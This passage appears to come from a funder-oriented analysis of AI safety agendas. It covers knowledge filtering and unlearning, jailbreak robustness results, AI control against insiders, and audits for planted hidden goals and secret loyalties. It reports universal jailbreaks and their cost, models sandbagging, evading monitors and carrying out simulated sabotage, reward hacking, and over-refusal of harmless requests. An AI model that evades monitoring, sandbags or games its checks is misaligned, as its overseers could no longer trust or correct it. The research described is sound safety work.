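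O'Brien, Casper and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scored 46 per cent on the biology part of WMDP, so a good score can come partly from guesswork. They therefore left out questions that other models could answer without seeing the question, and ran a harder version in which the model never saw the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder version, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

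The filtered models also withstood up to 10,000 steps of retraining on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of relevant biology text, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after pretraining. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues admit that this is not much retraining in absolute terms, since anyone able to run a hundred steps could probably run thousands. They think finding good training material may be the bigger obstacle for an attacker. WMDP and its accompanying data cost more than $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble.

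Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information that someone puts in the prompt. The filtered models did well on biology questions when given the abstract of the relevant paper. A safeguard that scrambles the model's internal activity on dangerous topics blocked this, but no combination of defences withstood both retraining and supplied text. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues point out that a person who can find a paper for the model could also read it without the model. This is reassuring about simple facts, but less so about difficult papers, which a novice might need the model to explain.

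Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents. This removes a dangerous sentence from an otherwise harmless article and keeps the rest. Their models, with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to show real weapons skills, so Rathi and Radford tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology. Their largest token-filtered model was only as good at medical text as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power, compared with about 1/30 for document filtering. Both kinds of filtering worked better as the models grew, and token filtering was ten times as resistant to retraining as a leading unlearning method.

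Rathi and Radford also tested whether a model has to understand a dangerous subject to refuse questions about it. Their filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than the unfiltered one. That makes it easier to use filtering and refusal training together.

A third approach keeps the dangerous knowledge in a part of the model that the developer can remove. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, added modules to a model to hold what it learned about subjects such as virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics. Switching off a module had nearly the same effect as filtering the training data in models of up to 5 billion parameters, and the knowledge was harder to restore by retraining than after ordinary unlearning. A company could train one model and offer versions with and without virology. For existing models made up of many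 specialised sub-networks, *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) proposes moving the hazardous knowledge into a few sub-networks and then removing those.

Funders should not assume that the resistance to retraining reported in *Deep Ignorance* extends to the specialised models that biologists use. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that the developers of two biological models, Evo 2 and ESM3-open, excluded certain viral data from training. The paper tests this kind of safeguard by training protein models of various sizes on filtered data and measuring how much computing power it takes to restore what was missing. AISI's October summary, *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), calls the filtering effective and selective but "not necessarily durable" when someone retrains the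 model. Biological models are also usually smaller than leading language models, which makes them easier to modify.

### Capability control as a separate goal

Why should developers remove a model's ability to fulfil dangerous requests if alignment training already teaches it to refuse them? Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues argue in *Position* (February 2026) that "capability control" should be a goal separate from alignment. They define it as setting limits on what a model can do and enforcing them even when someone is actively trying to get round them.

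Siddiqui and colleagues argue mainly that alignment depends on context. An aligned model should discuss a poison with a toxicology student but not with a poisoner, and attackers exploit this by presenting harmful requests as educational ones. Capability control would make some things unavailable in every context, such as detailed guidance on making a human pathogen deadlier. They want developers to apply it to the training data, the model and the surrounding system, because each defence fails in a different way. For open-weight models, they consider control of the training data the strongest defence, since users can remove filters and retrain the model.

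Siddiqui and colleagues defend hard limits as a backstop for when alignment fails, in reply to the objection that a perfectly aligned model would not need them. They also conjecture that most of the performance models lose in alignment training is due to capability control rather than alignment itself, and they cite models that refuse harmless requests. But they accept that current training mixes alignment and capability control too closely to isolate the cause.

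A stronger objection is that knowledge in a large model is so interconnected that nobody can remove the dangerous parts without harming the rest. Siddiqui and colleagues answer that even imperfect removal makes an attack require more resources, and that most attackers have limited resources. This answer is good if most of the expected harm comes from such attackers, but much weaker if the worst attacks would come from states or well-funded groups, which could pay to restore the missing knowledge.

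The separation is also less clean when a capability has legitimate uses. Li and colleagues suggest giving ordinary customers the unlearned model and approved security professionals and virologists the original. Context then matters again, but the company assesses it when approving an account, rather than relying on the model to do so in each conversation. This may well be an improvement, because a company can check someone's employer and qualifications, which a chatbot usually can't. But it only limits who can use the capability, which still exists in the original model.

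Siddiqui and colleagues are right that the two goals need different tests. Researchers can test alignment by observing what a model tends to do, but to test capability control they have to find out what the most determined person could get out of it. A funder who counts only misalignment could easily overlook tests of capability control, although their results matter for both risks.

### Misuse and open-weight models

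Removing dangerous knowledge could reduce misuse most in open-weight models. Once a criminal has downloaded a model to his own computer, nobody can filter his requests, and the developer cannot recall the copy if it turns out to be dangerous. A company that runs a model on its own servers can filter requests and ban users, so removal is mainly a backup in case a jailbreak works.

In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), the molecular biologist Steph Guerra says her team found that several open-weight models were comparable in ability to the leading closed ones, and that removing the open-weight models' safeguards was trivial and cheap. Few developers seem to have checked how easily their own models' safeguards can be removed. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) finds that the technical reports for most leading open-weight models do not mention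 any tests of tampering.

Ordinary unlearning is therefore weakest on open-weight models, where removal is most needed. If the agenda includes only training that removes knowledge from a finished model, it probably has little effect on the misuse of these models. Including data filtering and removable modules could make the effect much larger. The work is similar enough for a funder to support it all under one heading, but she should not assume that unlearning is as durable as filtering.

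Even if one developer durably removes dangerous knowledge from its model, this achieves little while criminals can switch to another model. Unfiltered models that are already public will also remain available. Because filtering takes few resources, persuading the remaining developers to adopt it may prevent more harm than improving the technique.

The following invented figures show how much durability matters. Suppose that biological attacks make up a quarter of expected harm from misuse, and that half of this harm would involve open-weight or stolen models. If every developer of such models adopted a form of removal that prevented 40 per cent of those attacks, the reduction in misuse risk would be

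0.25 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.05

or 5 per cent. If attackers could usually restore the knowledge, so that removal prevented only 4 per cent of the attacks, the reduction would be 0.5 per cent. These figures are for universal adoption, so a single grant would achieve only a fraction of either.

The 40 per cent may be too high. Guerra describes getting information from a model as one small step towards an attack, and the novices in Hong and colleagues' trial mostly failed even with unrestricted models. A low WMDP score shows that a model lacks certain facts but does not measure how much harder an attack has become.

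Removal is also less attractive for cybersecurity than for biology. Few people need to know how to make a virus more transmissible, but anyone who repairs software needs to know how attackers break it. Hugging Face used open-weight models to help investigate a break-in by OpenAI's agents because the safeguards on leading closed models had mistaken its work for an attack, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. The investigation would have been harder if those open-weight models had lacked knowledge of how attacks work. Removal could even make misuse worse if it hampered defenders more than criminals.

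### A hostile system that knows less

According to AISI, a misaligned system might subvert safeguards against misuse. Removing dangerous knowledge avoids this weakness because a system cannot use an ability it lacks, even if it is misaligned. If developers could show that a model could not design a pathogen, they could rule out that route to catastrophe without first establishing the model's goals.

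But a capable system may be able to recover the knowledge. It could search online, since filtered models can still use what they read, or work the knowledge out from harmless information. Barez and colleagues give the example of a model that reconstructs a way to break into computers from basic programming concepts. A misaligned system could also spend far longer on this than most criminals would. Removal is therefore most effective against systems with limited abilities and no internet access, which are also less likely to attempt a takeover.

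Removing a model's knowledge of its own training and testing responds more directly to misalignment. Barez and colleagues suggest that it could also help diagnose it. If a model behaved worse once it no longer recognised tests, its earlier good behaviour would look suspicious. Such unlearning could make audits and scheming research more informative.

The knowledge is hard to keep from a model, however. An agent can often infer from its instructions that someone is testing it. Filtering out published descriptions of a test, such as the paper that the agents in the July attack had read, would not help if the model could find them online. A model may also need to know that it is an AI with human supervisors to follow their rules or report a problem to them.

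Removal can weaken other safeguards too. Barez and colleagues warn that a model that knows nothing about security flaws may introduce them by accident. Such a model would also be a poor monitor of another model's code. Developers could let the monitor keep this knowledge, but then they would have to protect and trust the monitor.

Removing dangerous knowledge does not change a system's goals. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which come from relatively few documents, but not for general tendencies such as toxicity or willingness to help with harmful requests. A tendency to deceive is probably more like these tendencies than like a precise fact. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) applies the removable-module idea to behaviour by directing unwanted habits into one part of the model during training and then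 deleting that part. If this worked for hidden goals, removal would deserve much more credit for addressing misalignment. But developers would first need a way to recognise the unwanted behaviour, and scheming is difficult to deal with because it is hard to recognise.

Unlearning should therefore get a small positive score for misalignment, mostly for projects that try to remove a model's knowledge of how it is overseen. A project that only removes facts about pathogens should score lower.

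### Who keeps the full version

Removal does almost nothing to prevent gradual disempowerment, since firms can replace workers just as easily with AI systems that lack virology knowledge. It probably won't affect racing much either, because filtering takes so few resources that it barely slows a developer down.

Removing dangerous knowledge could either increase or reduce the concentration of power. Better removable modules would make it easier for the developer to reserve the full model for itself and its approved customers. That may be harmless if the public version lacks only knowledge of how to enhance a virus, but it is more worrying if the public version lacks hacking knowledge, because those with the full model could use that knowledge to help stage a coup.

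But filtering could also spread power more widely, by making it safer to publish a model's weights. AISI notes that developers have sometimes cited filtering to justify publishing weights. In July more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter supporting open-weight models. According to CBS News, they wrote that defenders "need access to models with comparable capabilities" to those attackers use. A filtered open-weight model could give many people most of the benefits of advanced AI without the most dangerous biological knowledge. But if a developer publishes a model because it wrongly believes the filtering will last, the release could increase misuse, and nobody could reverse it.

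## Jailbreak robustness and safeguards on use

A company that keeps a model on its own servers can leave dangerous knowledge in it and try to control what customers do with the model. Jailbreak robustness concerns the model and its filters, but companies also monitor customers' accounts and sometimes check who the customers are. The better these other measures work, the less an improvement in robustness adds.

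### The layers of protection

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 (2026) describes several layers of safeguards. The first is refusal training, which teaches the model to decline dangerous requests and answer harmless ones. In OpenAI's biology tests, GPT-5.6 Sol responded safely to 94.3 per cent of the most severe prompts, slightly below GPT-5.5's 95.8 per cent. But it wrongly refused only about 1 per cent of harmless requests, down from 8 per cent.

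Classifiers form a second layer. A fast one checks whether a conversation concerns biology or hacking. If it does, a more capable model reads the conversation and blocks anything too risky. Some classifiers read the main model's internal activity instead of its text, and can pause an answer while another check runs. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, the whole system caught 94.8 per cent of high-risk biology content and 80.6 per cent of high-risk cybersecurity content.

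OpenAI trains the refusals and the classifiers separately, so that a trick that defeats one is less likely to defeat the other. If the two layers failed independently at the rates above, about 0.3 per cent of severe biology requests would get past both (0.057 × 0.052). A skilled attacker would succeed more often, because they would look for requests on which both layers fail.

Account monitoring follows one customer across many conversations. Someone who keeps asking for help with linked break-ins may look suspicious even if each request could be innocent. OpenAI may then review, restrict, or ban the account.

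Identity checks make a ban harder to evade and let a company give vetted people more help. OpenAI has such programmes for biology organisations and security professionals, though it still monitors these users and refuses the most dangerous requests. Checking everyone is much harder. When the US government barred foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all users until the government lifted the order (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Nationality is harder to check than whether a customer has used a false name, but the episode suggests that Anthropic knew little about who many of its customers were.

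### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

The most thoroughly documented classifiers come from Anthropic. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes classifiers designed to stop universal jailbreaks, strategies that get detailed answers to nearly all the harmful questions in a field. An amateur who wants to make a weapon needs many correct answers and can't tell which ones are wrong, so a jailbreak that works only occasionally would help much less.

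Sharma and colleagues wrote a "constitution", a plain-language list of allowed and forbidden content, and had a language model use it to generate many harmless and harmful examples. They trained two classifiers on these examples, one to check requests and the other to check the main model's answers as it produced them. If a new danger appears, the developer can change the list and generate new examples.

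The researchers then invited 405 people to break a prototype, with rewards of up to $15,000. Participants had to make it answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They spent more than 3,000 hours trying, by the researchers' estimate. Nobody got all ten answers with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. When the answers had to be about as detailed as the unprotected model's, nobody got more than six.

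The prototype also refused far more harmless requests than later versions. Sharma and colleagues therefore trained a more practical version, which blocked over 95 per cent of jailbreak attempts in an automated test, compared with 14 per cent for the model without classifiers. It refused an extra 0.38 per cent of real customers' requests, or about 1 in 260, and increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7 per cent. These are good results, but the 3,000 hours of human attacks were on the prototype, so they do not show that the more practical version was equally hard to break.

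Anthropic's next version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), used less compute and wrongly refused fewer requests. The researchers first had people attack the older design again, and counted a vulnerability as serious if it produced sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions. The older design checked requests and answers separately. The researchers replaced it with a classifier that reads each answer together with its request. They later divided the work between a classifier that uses little compute and checks everything, and a better one that checks only suspicious cases.

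| Design | Attempts | Serious vulnerabilities | Per 100,000 attempts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Separate checks on requests and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 |
| Request and answer read together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 |
| Read together, in two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 |

The two newer designs had 7 serious vulnerabilities between them, compared with about 15 expected at the older design's rate. That is a fairly convincing improvement, although Cunningham and colleagues changed the questions and rewards before testing the two-stage design.

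The final system also uses probes, very simple classifiers that read internal activity the main model already computes. It flagged only 0.05 per cent of real traffic and used a fortieth as much compute as the single classifier that read requests and answers together. That classifier had used about 50 per cent more compute than the older design, so the final system may use roughly a twenty-seventh as much as the older one. In more than 1,700 hours of attacks, nobody found a universal jailbreak that answered all eight questions in as much detail as an unprotected model.

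The fall in cost matters for structural risk as well as misuse, because it gives a developer racing its competitors much less reason to omit the safeguard.

But outside experts found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version, with substantial effort and automated tools. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

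Some jailbreaks make a model less useful to the attacker, but defenders can't count on this. Two of the attacks on the older design cut Claude Opus 4's score on a difficult science test from 74.2 per cent to 32.3 and 49 per cent. However, OpenAI's automated search found a universal jailbreak that lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate at hacking only from 83.6 to 83.0 per cent. With OpenAI's safeguards on, the same attack initially succeeded 10 per cent of the time, and after further work it never did.

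### How much effort a bypass takes

A good defence makes jailbreaks slower and harder to find. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares the safeguards of two leading models released six months apart. Breaking the first took an expert 10 minutes with an attack that was already public, while breaking the second took more than 7 hours and required a new attack. Both tests concerned biological misuse, which companies defend against most heavily.

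Xander Davies, whose AISI team tries to jailbreak models, said that it had broken every model it had tried. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that one model's safeguards held for about 5 hours on biology but only about 10 minutes on other subjects. Davies attributed the progress in robustness to companies' investment in safeguards, because more capable models were not much harder to break. In data from a public competition, differences in capability explained only about a tenth of the differences in robustness. Developers therefore can't expect the problem to disappear as models become more capable.

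AISI's more recent results on cybersecurity are less encouraging. According to The Decoder, AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had flagged. OpenAI updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking the final version. AISI then found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of its tests of GPT-5.6, often within hours. OpenAI worked to fix the ones AISI reported, but AISI expected further testing to find similar jailbreaks.

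AISI could read the safety monitor's reasoning and the exact wording of its rules, and it learned immediately how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. An equally skilled outsider without this information would probably need much longer to find a jailbreak. But once one person finds a jailbreak and shares it, less skilled people can use it too, so the average criminal's lack of skill may not provide much protection for long.

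OpenAI has since reported that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also says that Astra resists jailbreaks better over longer tasks. OpenAI ran these tests itself, and a new attacker may well succeed more often than the results suggest.

Other companies' models are far easier to break. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026), a study for the research nonprofit FAR.AI, tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The model refused every harmful request made directly, but three attacks, which took roughly 15, 45 and 150 minutes of effort, succeeded in 98 to 100 per cent of cases in every field tested, including cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction. The quickest was a public attack on an earlier DeepSeek model and worked unchanged. The jailbroken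 model kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and programming.

Fortune (2025) reported in February that DeepSeek's R1 model had failed all 50 jailbreak tests in an earlier evaluation by researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania. Struppek and colleagues used different prompts, so the two sets of results can't measure change precisely, but they show little sign of progress. DeepSeek could still add filters to the version on its own servers, which Struppek and colleagues attacked, but it cannot patch copies that people have already downloaded.

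A success rate of 98 per cent means that the model almost always gave the kind of help its developer had trained it to refuse, not that 98 per cent of would-be terrorists could make a weapon.

In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI also compared four leading models by estimating what a low-skilled attacker would have to spend to find a jailbreak that worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field. For xAI's Grok 4.5, $58 was enough to cover every field, and for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro the cost was under $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and estimated that finding one would cost over $14,000.

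AISI's success against GPT-5.6 does not contradict this, because its experts had inside information and could adapt to what they learned, whereas FAR.AI mostly recombined known techniques. FAR.AI found that expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks for some models about tenfold, so $14,000 is an estimate for one kind of attacker, not for every way of defeating the model.

The gap in robustness between models limits how much a better safeguard at one company can achieve. Suppose the safeguard stops 80 attackers who would otherwise have succeeded, but 60 of them move to a model that costs $58 to break. If that model is just as helpful to them, the safeguard has prevented only 20 attacks. FAR.AI argues that every weakness it found has a defence that another developer already uses. Getting weaker companies to adopt these defences may therefore prevent more misuse than slightly improving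 the strongest safeguards.

Even so, the strongest safeguards have some value if the best-protected models are also the most capable, because an attacker who switches to a less capable model gets less help. That value is greatest for abilities that few models have.

### Managing misuse with breakable models

These results support Greenblatt's assumption that models will remain breakable. Redwood Research's *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI*, by Greenblatt with contributions from Buck Shlegeris, argues that companies can still prevent mass harm by making attacks slow and risky. Greenblatt's plan for biological misuse combines vetted access, monitoring, human review and permanent bans.

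The main advantage of checking customers' passports and banning them after a few suspicious questions is that it denies attackers practice. Attackers found about one serious vulnerability in Anthropic's older classifiers for every 53,000 attempts, and a customer under these rules could never make that many. Attackers could practise on open-weight models or another company's service, but they would not know whether what they had learned would work against monitors they had never seen.

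Greenblatt wants companies to test whether their safeguards would catch people seeking help with bioterrorism. Experts in biology and language models would practise on a copy of the system built from open models, then try to ask the real system roughly 50 varied questions on bioterrorism. The safeguards would pass only if the team were very likely to get caught. This test is more relevant than one that lets people attack a model for weeks without penalty.

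OpenAI similarly expects serious hacking to take dozens to hundreds of exchanges and a biological attack to require repeated troubleshooting, so it worries less about a single answer that slips through. OpenAI has an interest in believing this because it sells access to its models, but the failures of novices in the laboratory trial provide some independent support, at least for biology.

The most important objection is that an attacker may not need many answers. Greenblatt recognises that between 1 and 30 might be enough if a model could supply an unusually good idea or point to exactly the right source. He doubts that this would help much but thinks it could be a crux. With his assumed 5 per cent chance of catching each question, the chance of catching the attacker falls quickly:

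| Questions needed | Chance of catching at least one |
|---:|---:|
| 100 | 99.4% |
| 30 | 79% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 1 | 5% |

To keep a 99.4 per cent chance of catching at least one of ten questions, the monitors would need a 40 per cent chance of catching each one (1 − 0.6^10 ≈ 0.994). OpenAI's classifiers catch well over 40 per cent of the questions in its biology test set. They might catch very few from someone with a universal jailbreak, and robustness research would then be valuable because it raises the chance of catching each question.

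A model could eventually be so much better than human experts at a narrow task, such as designing toxic molecules, that a single answer would give a malicious user most of what they needed to cause harm. A company might manage this risk in a specialized tool by having a person check every request, but it could not do so for a general model with millions of users. Such abilities would also attract states, whose agents can obtain false documents and have little reason to fear prosecution abroad.

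Greenblatt's plan is harder to apply to hacking even without such advances, because a model that writes good software will inevitably have some knowledge of how to break it. Requiring identification from every programmer may be impractical, and some customers will object to strangers reading their code. If customers can also train the model further, they may teach it things that the monitors don't understand. The plan allows more failures in hacking because most cybercrimes do limited damage, but an attack on a banking system or a power station could do much more.

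If a careful company keeps banning a virology student by mistake, the student may switch to a competitor with looser rules. The careful company then loses money, and the student's questions go to a service with worse monitoring. Applying the same rules to every company would remove this competitive disadvantage, so regulation is a more direct remedy than a better classifier.

None of these measures work on stolen or open weights. Greenblatt accepts this and would not let models that make bioweapons much easier to build become public until other defences were good enough. Removing dangerous knowledge, as described in the previous section, is one of the few model-level defences left. Open weights are therefore a serious objection to relying on Greenblatt's plan alone, but not a reason to spend more on jailbreak robustness, which also fails when weights are open.

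Greenblatt and Shlegeris's argument is most convincing when applied to amateurs who want biological help from a model hosted by a careful company. In that case, several imperfect layers of safeguards can probably stop most attacks. They also think better robustness "would still help considerably". A funder who accepts their argument should therefore give robustness work a positive score, but a lower one than the number of successful jailbreaks might suggest.

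### From jailbreakers to misaligned systems

Robustness can also reduce misalignment risk by making it harder for AI systems to exploit weaknesses in the models that check them. One such model is the reward model, which scores a system's answers during learning from human feedback. If it scores some bad answers highly, training may push the system toward them, even if the system never intended to deceive anyone. A more robust reward model would make fewer of these mistakes.

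This is in some ways a harder test than a jailbreak competition, because training can produce far more attempts than human attackers do, and the system may also learn about the checks. When AISI told GPT-5.6 Sol to aim for impossibly good scores on machine-learning tasks, the model sometimes took more sophisticated steps than GPT-5.5 to avoid the checks it expected.

There is some evidence that methods for preventing misuse can also help with misalignment. Sharma and colleagues designed their constitution so that developers could adapt it to cover misalignment, although their reported tests concern weapons. AISI has used probes similar to those in Anthropic's filters to detect sandbagging, when a model deliberately does badly on a test to hide its abilities. The probes worked well on small models regardless of task difficulty, but were less accurate on a larger model doing a complex task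 with tools.

OpenAI calculated that its existing monitors would have raised an alert before the Hugging Face break-in, which is also encouraging. Greenblatt thinks that work on monitoring customers transfers well to AI control, but he expects the solutions to misuse and misalignment to be mostly separate. Both views make sense if researchers can reuse skills and software but have to train and test each monitor for its own purpose.

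The main obstacle is that a filter may catch criminals' requests but miss sabotage hidden in ordinary-looking code. In AISI's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, monitors given only the model's actions were much less reliable than those also given its reasoning.

GPT-6 Astra shows why a funder should not assume that a model that resists jailbreaks is also safe in other respects. Astra is harder to jailbreak than GPT-5.6, but eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI also found its written reasoning substantially harder to monitor. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) adds that when researchers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could underperform on tests without detection and sometimes carry out simulated sabotage. These results came mostly from tests where Astra was given that instruction, so they show that it can do these things but not how likely it is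 to do them unprompted. In broader tests, Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break safety and security restrictions.

Classifiers that need little compute may transfer especially badly. They are attractive for detecting misuse because a company can run them on every conversation, but AISI warns that a weaker monitor may fail to interpret a more capable model's output. Probes could partly avoid this problem because they read the capable model's internal activity. They could still fail if training changed that activity in a way that hid the behaviour they were built to detect.

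A funder should therefore give jailbreak robustness a moderate score for reducing misuse of hosted models and a small positive score for reducing misalignment risk. Work on reward models and on monitors for AI agents should score higher on misalignment than work that only makes a chatbot refuse more reliably. Researchers could test whether hardening a monitor against human jailbreakers also helps it catch sabotage by AI systems. They would train AI systems to evade two monitors, only one of them hardened, and measure whether the hardened one catches more sabotage.

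## AI control, interpretability audits and scheming research under a wider count of risks

Researchers developed jailbreak robustness to stop human attackers, and it may also help against misaligned systems. AI control, interpretability audits and scheming research began with a misaligned system as the adversary. A funder who also counts misuse and structural risk needs to know how much these three agendas would help against criminals, disloyal employees and leaders who want too much power.

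### Control and human insiders

AI control uses much the same access limits and monitoring as companies use against employees they do not trust. Shah and colleagues expect AI systems to do narrower jobs than employees, so a company can restrict them more tightly.

These measures often work regardless of who intended the harm, as with the engineer who copied a model's weights. If an AI agent maintaining a bank's software tries to send customer records to an outside server, a rule limiting where it can send data will block the transfer, even if the agent was following a criminal's instructions hidden in a file it had read.

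Control does more against misuse when people use agents to act than when they only want advice. An agent that attacks a computer network has to run commands, and a monitor can check them. Someone who asks how to grow a virus can take the answer to a laboratory, where no monitor will see how they use it. Control should therefore get more credit for reducing cybercrime than for reducing bioterrorism.

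Protection also depends on whose computers the agent runs on. The bank's rules protect the bank, but not a hospital that a criminal attacks with an agent on his own machine. If the model runs on the developer's servers, the developer may still see the criminal's requests. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung suggest that control methods could use information about who uses which AI systems and how, much as account monitoring already does. No developer has this information if the criminal uses an open-weight model.

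In *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) apply the comparison with insiders to government policy. They point out that American agencies already run programmes against people whose authorised access lets them harm national security, intentionally or not. Most of these programmes define an insider as a person, so they may miss AI systems, even though such systems now run on classified military networks. Pistillo and colleagues want agencies to test each system in the setting where it will be used, monitor it continuously, and add control measures that would prevent harm if testing and monitoring both failed.

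Pistillo and colleagues call AI insiders "functionally indistinguishable" from human ones, which goes too far. An agency can put a model through the same test a thousand times, which it can't do with an employee. But a flaw in one copy of a model is probably present in every copy, so a single vetting mistake could affect a whole workforce. Pistillo and colleagues accept that a model that misbehaves in a laboratory test will not necessarily do so at work.

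Better AI control may add little protection against an employee who copies files by hand, because agencies with insider programmes already monitor what people do on classified networks. It should add more against an employee who tells an AI agent to copy them. The agent can copy far more files, and a programme designed to watch people may not connect the agent's actions to the employee who gave the order.

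### Operators who control the controls

Control measures only constrain people who lack the power to change them. Pistillo and colleagues cite Terry Childs as one example of a human insider. Childs was San Francisco's principal network engineer. He had legitimate administrative access to the city's fibre-optic network and denied others control over parts of it. Stricter limits on ordinary staff would not have helped much, because he was one of the people who ran the network.

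The head of an AI company could be in a similar position with far more at stake. Forethought names leaders within AI projects as the greatest source of risk from secret loyalties, ahead of government officials and foreign adversaries. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on AI systems that companies use internally, warns that a small group could use such systems to stage a coup. A group with authority over the safeguards can have them removed.

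Suppose that junior staff account for a fifth of the expected harm from insiders and leaders for the rest. Suppose also that control prevents 60 per cent of the harm from people who cannot switch it off. It then removes

0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12

or 12 per cent of the risk from insiders. A better monitor that prevented 90 per cent would raise this to 18 per cent. But if the company kept the old monitor and gave an outside body a veto over changes to it, and the veto worked for half of the harm from leaders, the reduction would be

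0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.36

or 36 per cent. On these invented figures, the veto adds four times as much as the better monitor, and it is a matter of company law and contracts rather than machine learning.

Technical researchers can at least test for the problem. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung recommend that safety evaluations routinely cover misuse by a system's designers and by people who steal its weights, as well as by users. The red team that tests a company's control measures could also play a senior employee and report which safeguards still work.

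*AI Behind Closed Doors* also describes how power could shift without a plot. Governments might come to depend on a company's AI for critical strategic operations, which would give whoever controlled the AI power over them. Good AI control could make this more likely, because officials would be more willing to hand such operations to a system they did not fully trust. Control's structural risk score could therefore be slightly negative, even before counting its uncertain effect on racing. Its misuse score should be moderate for agents and junior staff, and close to zero for plots by leaders.

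### Blind searches for a planted goal

A leader who removes the controls may still leave evidence inside the model. In 2025, Anthropic tested whether auditors could find a planted objective. Its researchers gave a model a hidden objective of reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how training scores a model, and trained it to conceal this. Four teams that did not know the objective searched for it with different levels of access, and three found it, according to Sheshadri and colleagues. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* adds that asking the model directly never worked under realistic conditions. Sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into parts that people can interpret, recovered the objective.

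This was encouraging, but the test was small and easy in one respect. The teams' task was to uncover a hidden goal, and Anthropic included no harmless models as decoys, whereas an auditor of a real model has to consider that there may be nothing to find.

Anthropic gave the same test to an AI agent, because people who have learned the answer cannot take it again. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that the agent also uncovered the hidden goal, using conversation, data analysis and interpretability tools. Anthropic has since used such agents to help audit its own models, starting with Claude 4.

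The 56 models in Sheshadri and colleagues' benchmark were harder to audit. An AI investigator made ten guesses about each model's hidden behaviour and succeeded if any was right. It succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs with ordinary conversation alone, and in 58 per cent with the most useful tool, which had a second AI model write many varied prompts.

Interpretability tools did less well. On the models that were easiest to audit, the average success rate with them was 46.9 per cent, compared with 40.2 per cent for conversation alone. On the models with the strongest training against confession, the investigator did slightly worse with the tools than without them. One tool altered a model's internal activity to make it more honest, but models then often confessed to faults they did not have. The investigator followed these false leads, and its overall success rate fell to 22.3 per cent.

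Sometimes a tool found good evidence but the investigator did not follow up on it. One model cheated on programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test answers without solving the problem. A sparse autoencoder showed that the model's activity related to competitive programming, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and coding. Better investigators may therefore learn more from the same tools.

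The agenda deserves a higher score if a funder defines it as the search for hidden goals by whatever method works than if she limits it to methods that look inside a model. The benchmark gives her little reason to expect those methods to achieve more than careful conversation can.

Anthropic reported better results in January 2026. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) had a person and an auditing agent examine five models together. The pair identified all three models that the researchers had trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of the two harmless ones. But this problem was easier, because the researchers had not trained the saboteurs to conceal what they were doing.

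Concealment seems to make a large difference to how well audits work. *How to train your model organism* (2026) describes audits of models with planted biases about race, gender or age. Auditors without interpretability tools succeeded more often with models that mentioned the bias more often in their written reasoning, with a correlation of 0.79. To some extent, then, the auditors were relying on what the models disclosed. They would have had less evidence from a model like GPT-6 Astra, whose reasoning OpenAI has found harder to monitor than its predecessor's.

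### Loyalty to one person

All these experiments used planted behaviours. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) warns that it is unclear whether tools that help find such behaviours would also help find ones that arise naturally. This is a serious doubt about using audits against accidental misalignment, but a less serious one for secret loyalties, because somebody has to plant them, much as the researchers planted these behaviours.

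The search also has a definite target. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* describes it as whether a model, when deciding what to do, gives a specific person or organisation a special role that it does not give similar ones. An auditor could give the model the same policy question several times, changing only which politician would benefit, and compare its answers and internal activity. If only one name changed the model's plans, the auditor would have reason to investigate further.

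The comparison can mislead. A model's training data contains far more about a president than about a junior minister, so the two names will produce different internal activity even in a model with no loyalty to either. A loyalty that appears only after a particular trigger may also leave less evidence inside the model than one that constantly affects its judgement.

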